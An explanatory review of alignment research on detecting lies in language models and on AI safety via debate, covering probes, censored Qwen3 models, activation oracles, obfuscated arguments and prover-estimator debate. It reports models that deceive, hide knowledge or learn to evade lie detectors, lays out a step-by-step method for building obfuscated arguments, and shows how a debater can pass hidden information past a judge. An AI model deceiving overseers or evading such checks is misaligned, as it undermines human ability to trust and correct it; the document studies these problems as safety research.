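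The researchers checked their own models by looking for indirect effects. For example, a model that treats the user as a woman should write "je suis allée" when translating her account of a trip into French, because the participle takes a feminine ending. On tasks like this, which were not in the training data, the newer Qwen model used the intended gender 78 per cent of the time and the older one 60 per cent. An earlier model from another group, trained to treat the user as female, still treated the user as male 23 per cent of the time.

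This kind of check is circular, as the researchers admit. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, they have to detect the lie somehow, so the test set can include only cases where the model's true belief shows in its reasoning or behaviour.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a behavioural definition of lying to label some of the roughly 200,000 examples it has collected from eight model families. It asks a model a question neutrally, then applies pressure, and counts it as a lie if the model contradicts its first answer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a similar test in which a model answers questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity in a harmful context, and Cooney and colleagues found mislabelled cases in that setting. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers currently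 lack the examples they need, which must be ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that none of the proposed workarounds seems sufficient alone.

### Falsehoods that nobody planted for the experiment

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses falsehoods that researchers did not have to create. Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. The researchers started with 960 questions generated by another language model and chose 90 that one of the Qwen3 models tended to answer inaccurately. They also compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers might contain, taking them from an uncensored model and checking them with another.

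Of several methods tried for getting the facts out, fine-tuning the smaller of two Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics gave the most striking result. Over ten answers to each question, the share of facts it revealed rose from 26 to 73 per cent. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must have known them already. Before fine-tuning, the failure to elicit them looked much like ignorance from the outside.

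It is less clear that the model had learned to be honest. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data and filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also made its answers more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their best techniques work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. No technique removed all the false answers.

When the censored model was shown its own answers as if another model had written them, it identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. But when the smaller model was asked directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Linear probes trained on unrelated facts nearly matched the first kind of self-check on the smaller model and did worse on the larger one.

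Some findings from planted secrets carry over to this setting and some do not. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied a varied set of lying models and also found that fine-tuning on generic anti-deception data was among the best techniques. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. In all their settings, the best technique was to write the first words of a passage and let the model continue. On the censored models, writing the start of the model's answer helped, but having the model continue the user's side of the conversation, which had worked in earlier audits, made the answers less honest.

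Casademunt and colleagues warn that a planted behaviour may be confined to a small part of the model, which would make it easy to detect. Mallen's models had an especially convenient structure, since they were trained to make errors when one name appeared and to answer correctly when the other did. On one of them, varying the wording of the questions reduced the average share of the gap that probes closed from 63 to 41 per cent. But Cooney's planted lies were much harder to detect than prompted ones. Planted falsehoods may therefore make a detector look better or worse than natural ones would. Neither study tested the same probe on planted and natural falsehoods in the same model.

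Developers could also use a good detector in training, by penalising the model for lies the detector catches. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this can teach the model either to be honest or to evade the detector. One condition for honesty was that the detector catch a high share of lies. The probes in the table above do not seem close to meeting that condition on trained lies.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using a model's tendency to please its evaluator. During training, the developers vary the quality of oversight and tell the model what that quality is. In deployment, they ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The risk is that the model might extrapolate only to what a somewhat better-informed person would believe, rather than to the truth. The breaker raised the same objection to better observers in the vault.

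### Questioning activations in ordinary language

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer arbitrary questions about them. Such an oracle is closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues described than a linear probe, which answers one fixed question. In one example, a model had learned to play the game Taboo, in which it must get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game from the model's activations. Oracles trained on more varied tasks did better, and even narrowly trained ones could generalise well.

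*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with evaluating these tools, which is that an oracle might use the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading, then answer as any reader of that text would. Such an oracle is very close to a human simulator, with the text in place of the camera footage, and it would match a true oracle on every question the text settles. Even the Taboo example would have this problem if the text included the model's hints, because the hints are meant to let a reader guess the word. A better test would use questions whose answers affect the activations but can't be worked out from the text.

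### Larger models and unfamiliar concepts

According to the complexity counterexample, honest reporting should get harder to train as the predictor grows. The trend so far is the opposite. Mallen's probes closed more of the gap on more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four of Cooney's detectors got better at catching prompted lies as the models became more capable.

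This is weaker evidence against the counterexample than it seems. The larger models answered the same kinds of question as the smaller ones, about trivia, sums and film reviews. Translation would be harder if a model used concepts more remote from ours, but these questions didn't require any. A larger model may well represent a fact such as the capital of France more clearly than a smaller one.

These tests are hard to run without known answers. Mallen and colleagues say they could not use questions that human experts cannot answer, because they would have had no correct answers to score against. Their hard questions are therefore only harder for people or for small models than their easy ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) went a little further by choosing a task at which models far outperform people. Its five human annotators were right on only 60 per cent of the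 test examples, and prompting a model with their labels did not bring out the model's full ability. Even in that task, people could understand the question and the answer, and the correct answers were on record.

Language models may also be unrepresentative for comparing the two reporters. A linear probe is far too small to contain a model of human reasoning, so it can imitate human judgement only if the language model already represents what people would think. Farquhar and colleagues expect that language models do, because it helps them predict what people write. A reporter may then need to compute almost nothing extra to imitate human judgement. A predictor trained only on camera footage would be less likely to represent human opinions, but it would also be less likely to represent diamonds in a way that a linear probe could find.

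## How obfuscated arguments defeat recursive debate

A reporter reads a model's internal state, whereas debate uses only what models say and relies on one model to expose another's falsehoods. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions whose answers people cannot check directly. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning. After training, developers can ask for an answer without running the debate.

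The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, training should push both systems towards honesty. Irving and colleagues regarded this assumption as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings but not others.

### One path through the argument

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be conceding that Bali is better than Alaska.

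The full case for an answer is like a tree, in which every claim branches into reasons and objections. A debate follows one path through it. The method is called recursive because each round takes up one disputed subclaim from the round before, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. The path is evidence about the whole tree only if the debaters choose it well. If Bob attacks the weakest point in Alice's case and the attack fails, the rest of her case is probably sound. The judge can then learn from the result without evaluating the whole case, just as a novice at Go can't evaluate a professional's moves but can see who won a game between two professionals.

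### What ideal play can reach

Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must also say how many there are below 500,000. If she gives the correct figure, 41,538, her total implies 36,961 in the upper half, which has only 36,960. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and within 20 rounds they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures and test that number.

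Irving and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, with an algorithm in place of the human judge. The algorithm must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If it only checks an answer proposed by a single AI, it can handle the problems in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. If it judges a debate with polynomially many steps, it can handle every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

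The proof is short because a textbook theorem does most of the work. It says that any yes-or-no question q in PSPACE has the same answer as a question of the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The question is whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on, after which a quick check H outputs 1. Alice chooses the moves marked ∃ ("there is") and Bob chooses the ones marked ∀ ("for every"). Alice can win whatever Bob does if the true answer is yes, and Bob can win whatever Alice does if it is no.

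A winning strategy may exist even if no one can find it. With 100 moves and two options for each, there are about 10³⁰ possible debates. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computation, who could search through them all. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They hoped that only the models' abilities would limit debate, not the human judge's.

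In their own experiment, the debaters came close to ideal play. Two programs were given a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, received only six pixels, which the programs revealed in turn. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 per cent with debate. But a debate lasted only six moves, and the programs simulated 10,000 continuations before each one, with full access to the judge. The program arguing for the false digit also had to name that digit at the start. Without that rule, the judge's accuracy with debate fell to 74.4 per cent.

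### Experiments with human debaters

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people stood in for the AI systems. The debaters knew more physics than the judges. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers gave up on a question about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky did, but nobody could explain why.

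The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they were looking for a systematic advantage for honesty, not a small statistical one. The early free-text debates did not work reliably, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them.

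The team therefore kept changing the rules to block each dishonest tactic it found. The main changes up to the end of 2020 were as follows.

| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| A debater evades questions | Both sides list their claims and objections, and the next round is about one of these |
| True claims add up to a misleading impression | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
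| A debater uses a phrase in two senses | Debaters can question an earlier copy of their opponent |
| A debater keeps returning to the same point | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the chooser's score |
| A debater overstates a probability | The score depends on the accuracy of the stated probabilities |

Ambiguity was especially troublesome. In a debate about a melting iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increased and so the water spilled over. The claim about displacement is true only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but the spill follows from it only if the phrase includes the air. Whichever part the opponent attacked, the dishonest debater could claim to have meant the sense that made that part correct.

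Cross-examination deals with this by saving a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement and asking the copy what the phrase meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it has to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting itself. People can't be copied, so the researchers devised substitutes, such as bringing in a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE, but this result also assumes debaters with unlimited computation.

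The scoring change shows how a rule that looks reasonable can reward dishonesty. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. If the more accurate forecast wins each time, a debater who says 99.99 per cent will beat one who says 98 per cent whenever the claim is true, which is 98 per cent of the time. A logarithmic score penalises the overconfident forecast so heavily in the other 2 per cent of cases that the honest forecast does better on average.

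### Arguments too large for either debater

These rules help an honest debater who knows where the flaw is. Barnes ran into a different problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't point to the flaw, and under the rules an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

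The same weakness affects the prime-counting game when the debaters' computation is limited. Suppose both know the exact total for an enormous range but have only rough estimates for most parts of it. The dishonest debater claims eight primes too many and divides the excess evenly between the two halves. The count claimed for each half is about four too high, which is less than the uncertainty in the estimates, so the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge. The same thing happens in the next round.

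Barnes and colleagues worked out how this affects the honest debater's chances. Each guess leaves out about half of the remaining errors. With eight errors and 20 halvings to reach a piece small enough to count, the chance of arriving at an error is about 8 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 131,000.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a general method for producing such arguments, which they called obfuscated. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is. The method is roughly this:

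1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Check that the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that if it is false, assuming it would help to support the answer.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
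5. Defend each of these two claims in the same way, and repeat.

After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

A version in formal logic shows exactly where the flaw goes. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a statement that both debaters think is 50 per cent likely to be true. The dishonest debater asserts A and also A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). If A is true, then A ⇒ F is false. If A is false, then A ⇒ F is true, because logic counts a conditional with a false premise as true. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and it is equally likely to be either. To defend them, the debater brings in two more uncertain statements, B and C, and asserts

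- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Exactly one of these four assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 assertions, and still only one is false.

The dishonest debater never has to write out a million assertions, because a debate follows only one branch at each of the 20 levels. Only the honest debater needs to know which assertion is false, and finding it would require settling the truth of A, then of B or C, and so on down the levels. The logic is proved, but the tactic works only if there is a supply of statements that neither debater can settle.

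### The factoring example

Factoring large numbers is a natural source of such statements. A primality test can show that a number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of them. For example, Fermat's little theorem guarantees that if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 64, so 91 is composite, but this calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. A computer can quickly do the same kind of calculation for the 617-digit number RSA-2048, although nobody has a practical way to factor it.

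Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does, reports the result of a primality test, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it doesn't, picks a number X, and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above X.

For simplicity, we can consider only the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, which include exactly one of its two prime factors. If the dishonest debater chooses X so that the factor is equally likely to be on either side, the honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false but not which. The dishonest debater then splits whichever interval the honest debater challenges, and repeats this each round. An honest debater who could always pick the interval containing the factor would factor RSA-2048 in about 1,000 rounds. One who guesses will almost certainly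 end up challenging a true claim that an interval contains no factor. After 20 rounds, the probability that the disputed claim is true is 1,048,575 in 1,048,576.

The honest debater's proof that the primality test works is also long, so the dishonest debater can likewise claim that it contains a mistake nobody has found.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that there is none, while failing to find a factor would be only weak evidence that none exists. Judges could also refuse arguments that depend on factoring. The researchers used the example to show how the tactic works, and their physics debates to show that it could be harder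 to spot.

### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

Honest arguments can also be long and conjunctive, meaning they fail if any one step fails. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 random steps of a million-step argument and finds them all correct. A sound argument would always pass this check, and an argument with a single flaw would pass it 99.9 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.001, so a judge who started out undecided would still be undecided. Unlike taking more readings of the sum of two unknown numbers, checking more steps does eventually help, but the judge would have to check a large share of the million.

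Debate is also harder because a judge's ordinary doubts about individual claims add up. In one honest argument about physics, the researchers had listed about 30 claims after expanding less than half of the argument. If a judge is 99 per cent sure of each of 30 claims and the doubts are independent, the chance that all are right is 74 per cent. Judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest debater on the smallest disputed points, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

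An argument can differ from the debater's actual reason for believing the answer without being obfuscated, so this difference isn't a reliable way to recognise obfuscated arguments. An honest expert may have reached her answer by intuition, and to persuade a layperson she has to construct a longer argument that she never used herself. A commenter on the 2020 post suggested a separate debate about whether an argument is suspicious. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that an expert's suspicion may only be a feeling, based on many earlier problems, that one approach will get messy and another won't. That feeling is hard to justify to a judge who hasn't solved those problems.

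The judge therefore faces this difficulty only if the honest debater cannot convince them that the other side could have found a flaw if there were one, a further condition that Barnes and Christiano state explicitly. If the honest debater can do this, as may be possible with the primality test, the obfuscated argument is much less effective.

### How strong the physics evidence was

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws except by looking at every claim. A commenter noticed that in the ball example, the honest debater gave the same probabilities that anyone would give if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

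Irving and others had raised the possibility several years before 2020 that the best play might take too much computation. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano added that people could create such situations deliberately, in ordinary language and on ordinary questions.

The observation was informal. The post doesn't report how often judges accepted the obfuscated arguments, and the researchers had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Barnes told Filan in a 2021 interview that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". The team had come up with several such arguments and judged from looking at them that people could get good at making them with practice. She thought she might notice something suspicious in an argument about mechanics, because she knew that arguments from energy are usually simpler, but she would have no idea what to expect in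 quantum physics.

Later work sometimes describes this evidence more strongly. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) cite the 2020 post for the claim that obfuscation "emerged naturally in prior empirical work", and infer that debates are likely to drift towards it in some settings. Barnes's pipes debate is a natural case, but she was playing both sides, and the published trees came from researchers looking for ways to break their own rules. The experiments show that skilled people could construct arguments they themselves could not fault, but not how often an AI trained to win debates would find the same tactic, which could be more or less often than people do.

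### What debaters with limited computation can support

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater's computation is limited, a debate can support essentially only what that computation can verify. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, they wrote, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a complexity class named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin can write any proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random choices.

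This would be a large loss, because ideal debate halves what is left of an argument each round and so needs only about 40 rounds for a trillion steps. Under the MA limit, if a single flaw would ruin the argument, someone has to write out all trillion steps and check them. Debate then adds little, because both sides could simply write down their whole argument and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through every step. That would still let people rely on arguments far too long for them to read, but only on those that are small compared with the computation used in training.

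Barnes and Christiano also recognised an exception for robust arguments, which fail only if they contain many flaws. If an argument fails only when at least 10 per cent of its steps are wrong, 50 random checks will find a wrong step in a failed argument 99.5 per cent of the time, however long the argument is. Later protocols build on a related property called stability.

The researchers expected many important decisions to depend on arguments that are neither short nor robust. Some of what a model learns comes from patterns in its training data instead of explicit reasoning. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that a model relies on because it worked throughout training. In a debate, the model could claim that the rule did well on the first half of the data and on the second half, and its opponent could challenge either claim. But neither debater would have a record of how well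 the rule did on each half, so neither could tell which claim to dispute.

The MA limit is much less secure than the PSPACE theorem. Barnes and Christiano presented it as an analogy and did not prove it. They had found no way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones under the debate rules they were using, but a proof would have to specify a class of debate protocols and show that none of them could do better. They also left open the possibility that debaters can reliably find the flaws in some restricted class of arguments.

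## Newer debate protocols and the lower bound they meet

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computation can support only arguments that someone can write out and check in full, or arguments that survive many errors. Researchers have since designed protocols for each kind and proved that the honest debater wins. These protocols still can't handle long arguments that a few errors can break. A lower bound from 2026 explains why, assuming that the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask people for it.

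### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a model that drafts legal contracts. Small mistakes matter (misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars), but having experts read an entire contract for every training example would be far too expensive. In their protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning in enough detail that a very patient person could check it all. Bob looks for a wrong step. If he names one, the judge examines only that step, and the verdict on it decides the debate.

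A dishonest Alice can still build an argument with a million steps and one flaw, but she has to write down every step. Bob can predict what people would think of each one, so he can check them in turn and find the flaw. If solving the problem takes T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

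That number can still be very large. People's judgements vary, so in one version of the protocol, described in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), Alice states a probability for each uncertain step, and the judge samples human judgements if Bob disputes it. If the final answer is no more sensitive than the individual steps, the judge accepts any estimate within 1/600 of the sampled value. The proof requires millions of judgements on the disputed step to measure a probability that precisely. The constants were probably chosen to make the proof easy, but the theorem doesn't show that a small number of judgements is enough.

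The tolerance also lets Alice shift all her estimates slightly up or down without losing, and Holland and colleagues show that she can use these shifts to pass on information unrelated to the question. The amount of information grows with the square of the shift and in proportion to the number of rounds, so halving the shift in a debate four times as long reveals just as much. They propose a check for shifts that persist over many rounds, which reduces the amount she can pass on but does not eliminate it. This result is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which is about whether the verdict is correct, but it means that Alice has some freedom to influence the judge in other ways even when the verdict is correct.

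The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is how much the debaters have to write. Suppose a claim rests on 99 subclaims, each of these on 99 more, and each of those on another 99. There are then 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom level. Recursive debate was attractive because it would follow only one path through such a tree, but in doubly-efficient debate the debaters have to write out the whole tree. A model that relies on a rule of thumb it learned in training may not be able to write out a checkable argument at all.

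The judge's reading time is much less of a problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Suppose Alice writes down the output of each of a million logic gates in a computation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits for the gate's number, one for Alice's value for the gate and two for the values of its inputs, which makes 23 in total. They prove that for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

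This proof again gives the debaters unlimited computation, so Bob can always find the faulty gate. It therefore doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, where the difficulty is finding the flaw. The paper also shows how hard it can be to prove limits on debate. For problems in NP, raising the lower bound on how much the judge must read from log n to log n + 6 would prove that some problem needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The best proven bound for an explicit problem is about 5n. The absence of a stronger lower bound is therefore only weak evidence that debate can do better.

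### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate tries to keep the single path through the tree. Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the first version in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026. Under the older debate rules, Bob had to say which of Alice's subclaims was false. In prover-estimator debate, he only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to say where his estimates are wrong.

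1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the claim itself. Alice gains if it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
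5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict, and in which direction.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which on average increases with the probability Bob gives to her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor each round.

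The previous section's example in formal logic shows why hiding a flaw no longer helps a dishonest debater. The debater defended a false claim F with two assertions, "A" and "if A then F", exactly one of which was false. Bob doesn't know which one is false, so he gives F a probability of zero and each assertion a probability of 50 per cent, with no chance that both are true. His figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then has to pick one of the assertions and say whether 50 per cent is too high or too low. She doesn't know which assertion is false either, so her expected gain is zero, and dividing the assertions further doesn't help her. She also doesn't get the starting payment, because Bob gave her answer a probability of zero.

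### Why a dishonest Alice cannot profit

The soundness proof shows that Bob can do something similar against any strategy Alice uses. His probabilities must be indistinguishable from the truth, meaning that any test Alice could carry out would show at most a small difference δ between them and the right answers, on average over many questions. She then can't predict the direction of his errors well enough to benefit from them.

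To construct these probabilities, the proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If one of Alice's tests can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, they are adjusted in the direction the test indicates, and this repeats until no test can. With q subclaims at a time, a standard result about online gradient descent guarantees that the process stops after roughly 2^q/δ² steps. The finished Bob only has to repeat these adjustments, using Alice's own abilities at each step, so he doesn't need vastly more computation than she does.

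Nobody can run this construction, because each adjustment compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable Bob of moderate size exists, but not that training would find him. It also holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so Alice could still get away with lying about some of them.

### Why an honest Alice needs a stable argument

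When Alice is honest, the danger is instead that Bob spreads a large lie thinly over many subclaims. The protocol protects her only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in each of Bob's probabilities for the subclaims always lead to an error of at most ρε in the probability they imply for the main claim.

Suppose ρ is 4 and there are three levels of subclaims. The starting payment is 1/256, and the stakes are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 in the three rounds and 1 for the final human judgement. Alice's answer is true, but Bob assigns it probability 0, so she loses the starting payment. To stay consistent, Bob must be wrong by at least 1/4 about some subclaim. Alice knows the right answers, so she picks that one. He must then be wrong by at least 1/16 about a subclaim in the next round and 1/64 in the round after. When the human judges the final claim, Alice gains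 at least 1/64, which is four times what Bob saved by lying. If he had started telling the truth earlier, he would have lost the same amount through the consistency check.

Suppose that every claim requires all 99 of its subclaims to be true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it, which makes him wrong by only 1/99 about each. After three rounds his error is only one part in 970,299, so Alice's final gain doesn't make up for the lost payment. Setting ρ to 99 would make honesty worthwhile again, but an honest Alice would be guaranteed a reward of only 1/99⁴, or about one part in 96 million, which is far too small to train on.

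Only honest arguments need to be stable. If Alice's answer is false, Bob can keep her expected reward low even if her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs toward rejection, and it rejects even true answers if their only available arguments are unstable.

### What the guarantee costs

Bob's errors must be small compared with the honest reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, or Alice might earn as much by lying. The size of the Bob in the proof grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, and therefore with ρ^(2(d+1)). For deep arguments, running this Bob can take less computation than checking all q^d claims at the bottom only if ρ is less than the square root of q. His size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), because he has to consider every combination of answers. With 99 subclaims that factor is about 10⁸⁹, so the theorem is useful only if Alice presents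 few subclaims at a time.

The paper also proves that in equilibrium Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The equilibrium assumes that Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice. The theorem also requires Alice to know the answers to all her subclaims, and to have stable arguments, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. In the example with ρ = 4 and three levels, guaranteeing 95 per cent accuracy means each condition can fail on at most one question in 25,600. Training might succeed under much weaker conditions, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

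### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the first version was wrong. Its definition of stability limited errors in each subclaim's conditional probability, meaning its probability given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits errors in each subclaim's marginal probability, meaning its overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, fixed it and became co-authors.

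The two definitions differ because errors can be correlated. Suppose that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, so that it would take 17 errors to overturn the majority. If each of the 66 independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, 17 or more errors will occur only about once in 5,000 cases. But Bob could instead claim a 39 per cent chance that 17 of the 66, chosen at random, are all wrong. Each paper would still have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, but the majority would be overturned 39 per cent of the time. Alice can pursue only one paper, and the next round uses only that paper's marginal probability. A limit on conditional probabilities would rule out this clustering in theory, but the protocol has no way to penalise Bob for it.

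The correction changes which arguments count as stable. The 2025 post described an argument as stable if, for example, someone who gives each subclaim a probability of 90 per cent should give the main claim 95 per cent. Under the new definition, no argument can meet this standard if its main claim is false whenever all its subclaims are false. Bob can assign all of his 10 per cent doubt to the case where every subclaim is false, so the main claim gets at most 90 per cent. ρ can therefore never be less than 1, and errors usually grow from one level to the next.

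The central idea survived, but anyone who had relied on the first theorem would have trusted it for the wrong class of arguments. The comments on the 2025 post discussed how useful the theorem was and did not address whether it was true. A new proof that few people have checked is therefore weaker support for a safety claim than the word "theorem" suggests, whether the claim is that a method works or that it must fail. One remedy is to verify proofs by computer, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had done for the 2024 protocol by formalising their main theorem about varying human judgements in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

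### Barnes's objection

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 post. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness. The 2020 problem was to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are long and fragile, because a judge who avoids being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated also rejects those honest ones.

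She hoped that the problem might be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because there is usually a short, stable argument for anything the debaters know. She suggested that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could recognise when debaters would be able to quickly locate any flaw in an argument. Mathematicians can quickly locate any flaw in the proof that a primality test works, because their concepts let them see quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, but nobody can do this for the factoring argument.

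Irving agreed with Barnes. He hoped for more experiments with human debaters and for datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, since he thought the follow-up experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked why the result shouldn't change people's views. He expected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that they threaten only completeness, and that the new theorem would be significant for these people. He also wondered whether Barnes's real concern was that the proof shows only that a small Bob exists. Barnes replied that her main point was about the original examples.

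She seems to be right about those examples. Consistent with her view, the revised paper states that the protocol "cannot distinguish between true and false arguments made via unstable decompositions". Pfau's point also stands, because the older recursive protocols could reward a dishonest debater for obfuscation and this protocol removes that reward. Barnes had called the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to change. The revision keeps the title, but its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

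How much this matters depends on how often stable arguments exist. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that, in the first version, a stable argument is always possible given enough independent pieces of evidence. They acknowledged that a judge may not be able to tell whether evidence is independent. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge cannot. He said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence for such a question.

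Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two models are similar and that Bob can see Alice's context or reasoning. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments he can't defend against.

### Checking in proportion to sensitivity

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that too few errors would overturn it. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that depend only on the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend what she said about it in the same way. A human judges the final subclaim.

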